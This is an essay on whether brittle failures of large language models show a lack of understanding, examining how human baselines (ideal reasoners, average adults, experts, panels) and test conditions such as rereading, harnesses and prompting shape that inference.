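# Human Error as the Baseline for Judging Failures of Machine Generalization

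## The argument from brittle behaviour to lack of understanding

In artificial intelligence, a system is brittle if it succeeds on familiar versions of a task but fails when the task changes in ways that should matter little or not at all. A system is robust if its performance holds up under such changes. Brittleness was once a main complaint against expert systems, programs built from explicit rules, as Hergert, Berend and colleagues recall in *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025). Researchers now report it in large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. One LLM correctly answered that "East" does not belong to a set listed as hearts, clubs and spades, but got the same question wrong when the order was hearts, spades, clubs.

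Many researchers take failures like this as a sign that the machine does not understand what it is doing. Understanding here means grasping how the parts of something depend on one another. The inference assumes that people, who do understand many things, would not fail in the same way. Testing this assumption requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, used as a standard for judging a machine.

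Set out as premises, the argument is short.

1. Whatever understands a subject performs robustly in it.
2. This machine does not perform robustly in the subject.
3. So this machine does not understand the subject.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and experiments have often confirmed the second. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a language model called BERT that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", hinted at the right choice. When they rewrote the test to remove the clue, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. It is hard to believe that the score of a reader who had followed the arguments would have dropped so far.

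Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Krakauer, her colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, call the unpredictable errors and poor generalization of AI systems "key indicators of their lack of understanding". They are describing systems that predate LLMs, such as those for face recognition and machine translation, but add that the best LLMs at the time of writing were still prone to brittleness and unhumanlike errors. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on how to test language models, makes the same inference about recent models. It infers a "fundamental brittleness" from their conceptual inconsistency, and concludes that they lack a key component of robust, human-like understanding.

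### Why the first premise is about people

The claim that anything that understands is also robust can only be supported by cases of understanding, and people are the only case that nobody in the debate disputes. Mitchell and Krakauer observe that scholars have nearly always discussed understanding with reference to humans and other animals. Their own account describes people, who form mental models of causes and use them to make robust predictions, generalizations and analogies. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence*, the barrier is explicitly a belief about humans versus machines, that humans can understand the situations they meet while even the most advanced machines do not yet have a humanlike grasp of the concepts involved.

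The comparison with humans is plainest in Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite for their remark about brittleness. The essay lists programs that misread an image when the lighting changes or a filter is applied, and programs that play a video game at superhuman level until someone changes the background colour or moves the paddle. Mitchell calls these failures "unhuman-like" and says the image changes do not affect human recognition "in the slightest". That is reasonable for mild distortions of pictures, but it may not carry over to reasoning, where the altered item is a question that someone has to think about. The essay contains no measurements of people on such questions.

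Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) point out in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that when critics infer from a model's failures that it is not truly reasoning, they imply that people do not fail in the same ways. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt this, and one of their examples comes from earlier work on parity, which found that people who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistake 798 for odd. Anyone who holds strictly to the first premise must conclude that these people do not understand what an even number is, but most of us would rather give up the premise.

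### Two senses of understanding

How much the premise needs this kind of support depends on what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of account. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal features, such as representations that capture how the parts of a subject depend on one another. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems, or say what would have happened if things had been different.

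They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will say LOOK-UP understands more, while one who looks at inner structure will choose EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

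Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but not for 2.5. Asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Cases like this are why generalization, meaning success on cases beyond those a person or system learned from, is taken so seriously as a sign of understanding. On the ability-based account, LOOK-UP's failure shows that it lacks an ability. On the model-based account, the failure is indirect evidence that it lacks a model of how distance depends on time. Both accounts therefore place EQUATION above LOOK-UP, contrary to the ranking by test score.

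The example is a little too simple to settle real cases. EQUATION, which has the better claim to understanding, still gets 24% of the test wrong. It handles new times but goes wrong when air friction matters, so it is robust to one change and brittle under another. We also know exactly what is inside each program, so when one fails there are only two possible explanations. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, where the same failure may have several explanations.

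The first premise also has a different status on the two accounts. On the model-based account it is an empirical claim that whoever has the right inner model will perform robustly, and a failure is only a clue to whether someone has that model. On the ability-based account the premise is close to a definition. Mitchell takes this view in remarks reported in the Science News article *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, where she says that being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation is "the core of what understanding actually means". Experiments on people cannot refute a definition, but the definition applies to people too, so those who fail on altered problems lack understanding to the extent that they fail. Mitchell avoids this awkward conclusion if people do in fact succeed, and she points to their success on puzzles that use a scrambled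 alphabet, where the models she tested usually failed. Her argument therefore still depends on measuring how people perform.

### The argument in terms of probability

A weaker form of the argument treats brittle behaviour as evidence, not proof, that a model lacks understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the Robustness Strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a model has some capacity, it should perform robustly on any task for which that capacity suffices. When it fails on such a task, we should lower our confidence that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes. They compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student has cheated or has memorized questions that the tutor kept reusing.

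How much a failure should lower confidence that a system understands depends on how often those who do understand would also fail. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems understand a subject and 50 do not, and that each answers one altered question. If systems without understanding fail it 80% of the time, they produce 40 failures. If systems with understanding fail it 2% of the time, they add one, so 40 of the 41 failures come from systems without understanding. A single failure then raises the probability that a system lacks understanding from 50% to about 98%. If systems with understanding instead fail 30% of the time, they add 15 failures, and the probability rises only to about 73% (40 of 55).

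The arithmetic uses Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds, here even, by the ratio of the two failure rates. That ratio is 40 to 1 in the first case and 8 to 3 in the second. If those who understand failed as often as those who do not, a failure would not be evidence of a lack of understanding.

The human baseline is used in the calculation to estimate how often those who understand fail, but it can mislead in either direction. A machine might understand a subject and still fail for reasons that do not apply to people. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many models got wrong. They liken the mistake to a limit of perception, because an LLM receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Conversely, people make some errors because they are tired or bored, and a critic can fairly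 say that a machine should not be allowed those errors.

Hergert and colleagues judged whether language models understand sets without a human baseline. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 60 million questions of the type "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?", varying the wording, the order of the elements and the kind of set. Average accuracy was about 98.6%, with the weakest model at 94.7% and the best at 99.9%. From the errors they conclude that LLMs lack a crisp and robust concept of a set. They consider it reasonable to expect perfect performance on so simple a task, but they tested no people, and they list human experiments among the things they left undone. An error rate of 1.4% is evidence that a model lacks the concept only if people who have it fail much less often on the same questions. People may well do so, at least for the first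 hundred questions, but this is less obvious after several thousand near-identical ones.

Hergert and colleagues have evidence beyond the error rate. The models' errors depended on wording and order, and most of the models were more likely to wrongly accept a word related in meaning to the members of the set. Random slips would not follow that pattern. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the kind of error better than the claim that any error at all indicates a lack of understanding.

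### Why failures with one cause do not add up

Critics usually cite more than one failure, but each counts as separate evidence only if the failures are independent of one another. In the example with the 30% failure rate, three independent failures would multiply the odds of no understanding by 8/3 three times, bringing them to about 19 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

Suppose the failures are not independent. Perhaps the 30% who fail despite understanding share one habit, such as reading too quickly, that makes them fail all three questions, and the 80% who fail without understanding also fail all three for a single reason. Then the chance of failing all three is still 30% for someone who understands, rather than the 2.7% that independence would give, and still 80% for someone who doesn't, rather than 51%. The ratio stays at 8 to 3, and the probability of a lack of understanding stays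 at 73%, however many questions of this type the critic adds.

Real failures often share a cause. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "that boy is my son". Models kept giving the expected answer, that the surgeon is the mother, even when the riddle said that the mother had died or stressed that the surgeon was a man. The wording probably leads them too quickly to a learned answer. If so, failures on ten variants of the riddle amount to one piece of evidence. People's errors cluster too. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants averaged 71% on everyday cause-and-effect questions, and when a second group got some items again after a wrong answer, they tended to repeat the mistake. A critic who wants several failures to add up to stronger evidence has to draw them from tasks that are unlikely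 to go wrong for the same reason.

### Repairing the first premise

If people who understand a subject sometimes fail on altered versions of it, the strict form of the premise is false. Defenders of the premise can restrict it in at least five ways.

- They can limit it to suitable conditions. Whatever understands a subject performs robustly when nothing outside the ability, such as haste or a confusing answer format, gets in the way. This draws on the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the behaviour that shows it or fails to show it on a given occasion.
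- They can limit it to certain people, for example to those with training in the subject. The danger is a circle: if only people who pass the altered questions count as understanding, the premise is true by selection.
- They can make it a claim about the rate of error. Those who understand do fail, only less often than the machine in question.
- They can make it a claim about the kind of error, so that some mistakes are compatible with understanding and others are not. Mitchell's word "unhuman-like" already leans this way. Grzankowski and colleagues point out the difficulty, which is to say which departures from human behaviour should count.
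- They can make it a claim about recovery. Those who understand may answer wrongly at first, but they notice the mistake and put it right.

Each repair also changes what a critic has to show about the machine. Under the claim about recovery, a wrong first answer proves nothing until the machine has had a chance to correct it. Under the claim about suitable conditions, the critic has to rule out other causes, such as how the text is split into chunks, before blaming a lack of understanding. Under the claim about rates, a list of striking blunders is not enough, because it leaves out how many questions the machine got right.

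### What "people fail too" can show

Defenders of machine understanding often answer reports of brittleness by pointing out that people make the same mistakes. If people do, that is a good objection to the first premise, because one clear case of someone who understands and is brittle refutes a universal claim. Good data on how often such cases occur would also correct the probabilistic form of the argument by replacing a guess, such as 2%, with a measured rate.

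The reply removes one argument against machine understanding, but it does not show that the machine understands anything. A tired physicist and LOOK-UP may both fail to give the distance a stone falls in 2.5 seconds, but this is no evidence that the table understands physics, because the same mistake can have different causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single test, passed or failed, does not settle whether a system has a capacity. The reply also does not answer objections that don't depend on brittleness. For example, some critics whom Mitchell and Krakauer describe hold that a system without a body cannot understand the word "tickle", however well it uses it.

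The reply also does not cancel the evidence from a failure, unless people who understand fail about as often as systems that do not. With a 30% failure rate among those who understand, the odds were still 8 to 3 that the machine lacked understanding. A critic can accept those odds, but a higher rate would weaken the argument, and the rate will depend on which people one tests.

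## Which people should serve as the baseline

Researchers who compare machines with "humans" use the word in at least six ways. It can mean an ideal reasoner who never errs, the average adult, adults with a stated level of education, trained experts, the best of several experts, or a panel that gets credit for a problem if any member solves it. These standards differ widely, and a machine can beat some and lose to others on the same test.

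### The ideal reasoner

A researcher who marks a machine's answers against a key, finds some wrong and infers a lack of understanding is in effect comparing the machine with an ideal reasoner, though hardly anyone makes that comparison openly. Hergert and colleagues came close to this when they judged models' answers about sets without testing any people. A key is the right standard when the only question is whether the answers are correct, as it is for an engineer who needs a program to add up the loads on a bridge. An inference about understanding also requires knowing how often those who understand get it wrong, and anyone who relies on the key alone assumes they never do.

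The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the underlying mistake anthropofabulation. He coined the word for research on animal minds, where he thought psychologists were comparing animals with an exaggerated idea of human thinking, and he has since made the same criticism of comparisons between people and artificial neural networks. The word combines anthropocentrism, which treats the human mind as the measure of other minds, with confabulation, the sincere telling of a false story about oneself. A human baseline is an attempt to use people as the measure without the false story. Anyone who accuses a comparison of anthropofabulation therefore has to test people in each case and show that they fall short of what the comparison assumed.

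In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys of nine published AI tests with people's answers. They gave 30 questions from each test to 117 people, who agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. Most of these tests concern irony, morals or social life, where a key may reflect little more than its compiler's opinion, so the 69.7% figure does not apply to arithmetic. On questions like these, a machine that matched the key 75% of the time would look unreliable even though it agreed with the key more often than people do.

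### The average adult and the educated adult

The obvious remedy is to test ordinary people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed version in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence. They would test each system on unpublished tasks covering ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and give a large sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school. They set this minimum because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling.

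Burnell and colleagues would report, for each faculty, the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, instead of reducing the sample to one average. A system might outperform 90% of people in memory but only 20% in attention. As a mark of near-universal superiority, they prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's top score, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. This is still a proposal, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

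A sample like this suits comparing a system with the general population. It suits the argument about understanding less well, because it mixes people who understand a subject with people who do not. Suppose half of the sample understands probability and fails an altered question 10% of the time, while the other half fails it 80% of the time. The average adult then fails 45% of the time. Suppose also that a machine without understanding fails 80% of the time and that the prior odds are even, as in the earlier calculations. A critic who uses the average adult's rate gets odds of 80 to 45 that a failing machine lacks understanding, a probability of 64%. The correct rate is the 10% for people who understand, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. So a baseline can also set human performance too low, which makes a machine's failure look like weaker evidence that it lacks understanding. Requiring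 a minimum level of schooling helps only if school taught the subject.

### Experts, the best expert and the panel

Experts are a better baseline for subjects that take training, and the strictest comparisons use the best experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design experiments in AI research and draw conclusions from the results. The model proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same coding agent as the models and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted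 each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The score is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 20 hours and the model 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Using the best expert attempt as the baseline sets a higher bar than using a typical expert's. The 24 experts covered eight tasks, an average of three per task. If experts' results on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one expert in five reaches. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs of each model per task, so the models' scores did not benefit from this selection. The drawback of using the best attempt is that one expert's good week can set the standard for a whole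 task.

A panel baseline takes selection further by counting a task as solved even if only a few members solve it. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. People averaged 60% on it, but each task was solved by at least two people. A system that scores 70% is ten points above the average person and thirty points below the panel, and both baselines come from the same human data.

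Much of the gap follows from arithmetic. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody solves it is 0.4¹⁰, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹. Together these come to about 0.17%, so at least two people will solve nearly every puzzle even though each has only a 60% chance. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so a real panel would do somewhat worse. The panel's 100% is good evidence that people can solve every puzzle in the set, but poor evidence of what one person can do. A machine compared with a panel of ten should therefore get ten attempts under the same scoring rule.

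### Tools and interface

The machine's side of the comparison needs as much care as the human side. A language model usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

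ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, shows how large the effect can be. It consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons across developers. Which score is fair to compare with people's depends partly on what aids the people had. If they could take notes as they played, a harness that manages notes gives the model a similar aid.

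Published claims often leave such details out. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers need to build human baselines more rigorously and document them more openly, from the design of the test through to the report. They complained, among other things, that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining the level of expertise they mean. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) take up this complaint in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for baselines would serve in most fields. A report should describe who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and elicited their performance, what they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. Differences in instructions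 and practice also belong in the report, since in one case that Lampinen (2024) describes in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures*, people had substantial training on the task and the models had none.

### The dispute over rereading

One small difference of this kind reversed the result of a much-discussed comparison. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) compared 400 people with seven language models on questions about short texts. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers asked each question several times and let the models answer either in one word or at length. The models as a group did no better than chance, although GPT-4 got 83% right across both answer formats. People got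 about 90% right. Dentella and colleagues concluded that current models fall short of human understanding of language.

They expected the objection that the best model should represent the models, so they also compared GPT-4 with the best people. Of the 400 participants, 51 made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some. This comparison again relies on selection, because it leaves out the other 349 participants, who presumably also understood English but each made at least one mistake.

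In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the text after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants, half of whom saw the text and question on one page, while the rest saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
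|---|---|
| o1 | 100% |
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat, one-word answers | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

People therefore do better than GPT-4 when they can reread and worse when they cannot. The model o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, beat both groups. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, identifies that model as o1-mini and reports that GPT-5 was also perfect.

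Even with rereading, the new participants scored about five points below the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the original average included two very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red, which made up 5% of the trials. But even if everyone got those right, they would raise a score of 85.2% to only about 85.9%. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps who signed up or how carefully they read.

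Whether rereading is an unfair aid depends on what counts as comprehension. Rakshit and colleagues argue that people usually take in language in sequence, with no chance to replay it, and that readers go back only when they have failed to understand. On this view, people who scan back and forth are solving a puzzle rather than comprehending. The argument holds for speech, but for written text it supports allowing rereading, because if readers go back when they have not understood, rereading is one of the ways they come to understand. A test that forbids rereading also measures memory. One item names five people in a single sentence about who avoided whom, and a reader who gets it wrong may have forgotten a name.

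Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has the whole text available when it answers. They still prefer testing people without rereading, because some models' word predictions correlate with how long people take to read words shown one at a time. But that correlation concerns how hard each word is to read, not what the model can consult once the question arrives. People who can reread are therefore the closer match for written comprehension. They beat all the models that Dentella and colleagues tested but lose to o1-mini and GPT-5, so for the newer models the ranking no longer depends on rereading.

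Barring rereading and limiting answer time make sense for finding out which sentences are hard to process in real time. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), participants saw a sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. Late answers counted as wrong, but a person who needed eight seconds may still have understood the sentence.

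The answer key is also a problem. In 40% of the items, the question is about an act that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, the key's answer to whether anyone kissed Mary is "no", though a reader might reasonably assume someone kissed her back. People made more errors on these items in all three sets of human data, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Rakshit and colleagues also had about 350 people re-mark 840 of the models' longer answers. Changing the mark wherever at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it moved 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models.

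Linguists and ordinary speakers can also disagree about grammar. Dentella and colleagues gave examples of sentences whose grammar GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 people to rate seven of these sentences from 1 to 7, and the ratings contradicted the linguists' verdict on six. That count treats any average above 3.5 as "grammatical"; a cutoff of 4, the middle of the scale, would make it five. People accepted "More people have been to Russia than I have", which linguists reject, and rejected "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which linguists accept as meaning that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. A model that errs by the experts' standard may therefore agree with most speakers of the language.

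Günther and Leivada, two members of the original team, have since returned to the items with Moskvina, Montero and colleagues. Their study, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), tested 480 native speakers, 40 in each of 12 languages. Participants worked at their own pace, and the main text does not address the objection about rereading. The researchers replaced 39 participants who failed check questions, left answers out or responded implausibly fast or slowly, so the human scores describe attentive people. In English, people scored 94%, against 91% for Grok-3, 82% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-V3. Across the 12 languages, people scored between 94% and 98%, and the models between 51% and 94%. In Japanese the gap was about 40 points, far more than the 12-point gain from rereading in English. These models are older than GPT-5,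 so the result may not hold for newer ones.

In a parallel argument about grammar, Leivada, Günther and Dentella did answer their critics. In the title of their reply, which *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites, they complain that applying different standards to people and models leads to overestimates of AI performance. The same complaint would apply to a test that lets only the machine consult the text.

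### Matching the baseline to the claim

A claim that a machine does not understand a subject needs a baseline of people who uncontroversially do. The claim depends on how often such people fail, which researchers cannot learn from an answer key or the general population. They have to identify these people by something other than their score on the altered questions, such as native language, a degree or years of practice, or they would exclude everyone who fails. The baseline should be native speakers reading at their own pace for the comprehension items, almost any adult for the questions about sets, and people trained in physics for a problem in mechanics. Researchers should use the group's typical performance, because a minority who make no errors does not show that understanding prevents errors.

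This rule is hard to apply to ARC-AGI-2. Nobody studies its puzzles beforehand, so there is no evidence of who understands them apart from people's answers. Its human scores measure how many puzzles people solve, but not the error rate of those who understand them.

A claim about usefulness should compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the job, using the tools they would have at work. TasteVal's experts are the right people for a claim about AI research, but they had to judge their experiments without AI help, which is probably not how they usually work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, many of which mention automating expert-level work without specifying whether the experts have AI assistance. A laboratory choosing between Opus 5.5 alone and a researcher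 who uses Opus 5.5 would also need a measurement of researchers working with the model. It would want to know that a run by the model cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's, though this has no bearing on whether the model understands the experiments it proposes.

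## When a mistake counts against an ability

People who understand a subject still get some questions about it wrong, and teachers do not take every wrong answer as proof that a pupil lacks the ability. Linguists and psychologists explain this by distinguishing competence from performance, as Noam Chomsky did for language in 1965. For example, most people find the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" nearly unintelligible. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) favors the explanation that English grammar allows the sentence, so people have the competence, but limits such as working memory impair their performance. This would explain why such sentences get gradually harder with each added level of nesting, and why a pronoun in the innermost clause can change the difficulty. The alternative explanation, that grammar forbids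 nesting clauses this deeply, would not account for either effect.

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, using examples from human and computer vision. Lampinen draws on his argument and on research into animal minds, where researchers know that two species may score differently only because they were tested differently. In the mirror test, for example, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may lack a sense of itself, or it may not care about the mark.

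Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Psychologists who study people use it in both directions, asking whether a good score came from cheating and whether a bad one came from nerves. Researchers who study language models use it almost only to warn that good scores may hide a lack of competence, so people's errors are attributed to circumstances and machines' errors to missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf do not count studies to support "almost only", but Lampinen lists several comparisons in which people had instructions or practice and models had neither.

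Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. The test questions may have been in a model's training text, so the model could well answer them correctly without having the ability being tested. We also have a great deal of independent evidence that people have abilities such as following English sentences. But neither point explains why a model failed on a particular occasion.

### Two biases and three auxiliary factors

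Millière and Rathkopf name two errors of reasoning. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a task designed to measure an ability must lack that ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that if a model succeeds by a different method from people's, its method cannot be general. They would call a network competent at addition even if it adds in a way no person does, as long as its method works for new sums. They would not call a giant table of memorized sums competent, for the same reason that LOOK-UP seemed to understand less than EQUATION.

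They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a capable model fail.

- **Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", was better English. The models often did worse than when the researchers simply checked which sentence the model treated as more probable. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from tracking it.
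- **Test-time computational bottlenecks** are limits on how much processing a model does before it answers, like asking a student to do a long calculation without pen and paper. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
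- **Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process in a network disrupts another. Small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, developed a general method but still made mistakes on new sums, because answers they had memorized earlier got in the way. Further training cleared the memorized answers out and the mistakes went.

### Nested grammar

Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models can match verbs to nouns across nested clauses. After "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", a model should prefer "interrupts" to "interrupt", because the boy is the verb's subject. The plural nouns on either side of "boy" make this the hardest pattern. In 2022 the team reported that models did worse than chance on it. People had done better in an earlier experiment.

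Lampinen noticed that the people and the models had been tested differently. The people had done 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, with feedback after each answer, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. He therefore showed Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google DeepMind, a few correct sentences before each question. These examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test and never had the hardest pattern. On that pattern the model's error rate was 92% with no examples, 19% with two and 16% with eight. (A caption in the paper puts every error rate with eight examples below 10%, but the appendix gives 15.8% for this pattern.) With two examples the model beat people on every pattern, and so did a model a tenth of its size. When Lampinen added another level of nesting, the error rate rose to 39%, which was still lower than people's on the easier sentences.

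An error rate of 92% in a choice between two verbs is far worse than guessing, so something must have pushed the model towards the plural. Lampinen compares testing a model without context to shouting the question at a stranger in the street. He suggests that a model trained on internet text, including careless forum posts and jokes, won't necessarily predict correct grammar. When the prompt doesn't show what kind of text the model is continuing, a general bias towards one verb form can decide the answer.

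To check whether the examples had taught the model the skill, Lampinen gave it examples with several nouns and verbs but no nesting. Errors on the hardest pattern rose slightly but stayed well below people's, so the examples mainly signalled that the sentences should be grammatical. The human test still differed in that people read Italian and had until the end of the sentence to report an error, while the models read English and had to choose the verb at once.

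The people may also have needed orientation to the task. Lampinen reanalysed the data and found that when people first saw the hardest sentences after training, they did not clearly beat chance. They seemed to improve with repetition, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance, and only 55 people completed the experiment, each seeing the hardest pattern five times.

More recent models do well on some tests of nesting and badly on others. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that GPT-4 stayed accurate at three or four levels, whereas people have great difficulty with more than one. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) asked harder questions about sentences with up to six levels, including what caused each event. Some sentences were plausible and others were odd, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered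 mail". Three models answering directly got about 80% right at one level and between 24% and 52% at six.

The same models can also "think", or write out intermediate steps before they answer. At six levels, thinking raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 18% to 59% on the hardest questions about plausible sentences, and from 43% to 92% on easy questions about odd sentences. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* claims that current models show no real gap between competence and performance, because more time or memory would not change what they do. These gains count against that claim. Thinking did not remove every failure, though, and Claude did worse with it on some simple questions, partly because its reasoning led it away from correct answers.

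Madhusudan and colleagues also conclude that people behave differently from models, because plausibility sometimes helped people and sometimes hurt them. The human test was a pilot with 24 volunteers. Three people answered six questions about one sentence for each level and type, so each human score is based on 18 answers. People scored 39% on the plausible sentence with three levels and 72% on the one with four. Four levels are unlikely to be easier than three, so the difference probably reflects the particular sentences and volunteers.

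### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, a b c d might become a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that this skill depended on the familiar alphabet, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) they shuffled some of its letters or replaced them with symbols. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used similar tests, including arithmetic in base 9. A general procedure should work about as well on the unfamiliar version of a task as on the familiar one.

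One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? The change replaces the last letter, t, with the next letter in this alphabet, n. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s.

On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 49%, 35% and 45%, and their scores dropped when the alphabet was unfamiliar. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could follow the order of the new alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the preceding letter correctly 97% of the time even for letters that had moved.

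Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled problems require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to number the letters. It did about as well as people with code and much worse without it. Their error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. On one type of two-place problem, it got nine out of ten wrong. It had used code to measure the step only in the one it got right, which fits the counting explanation.

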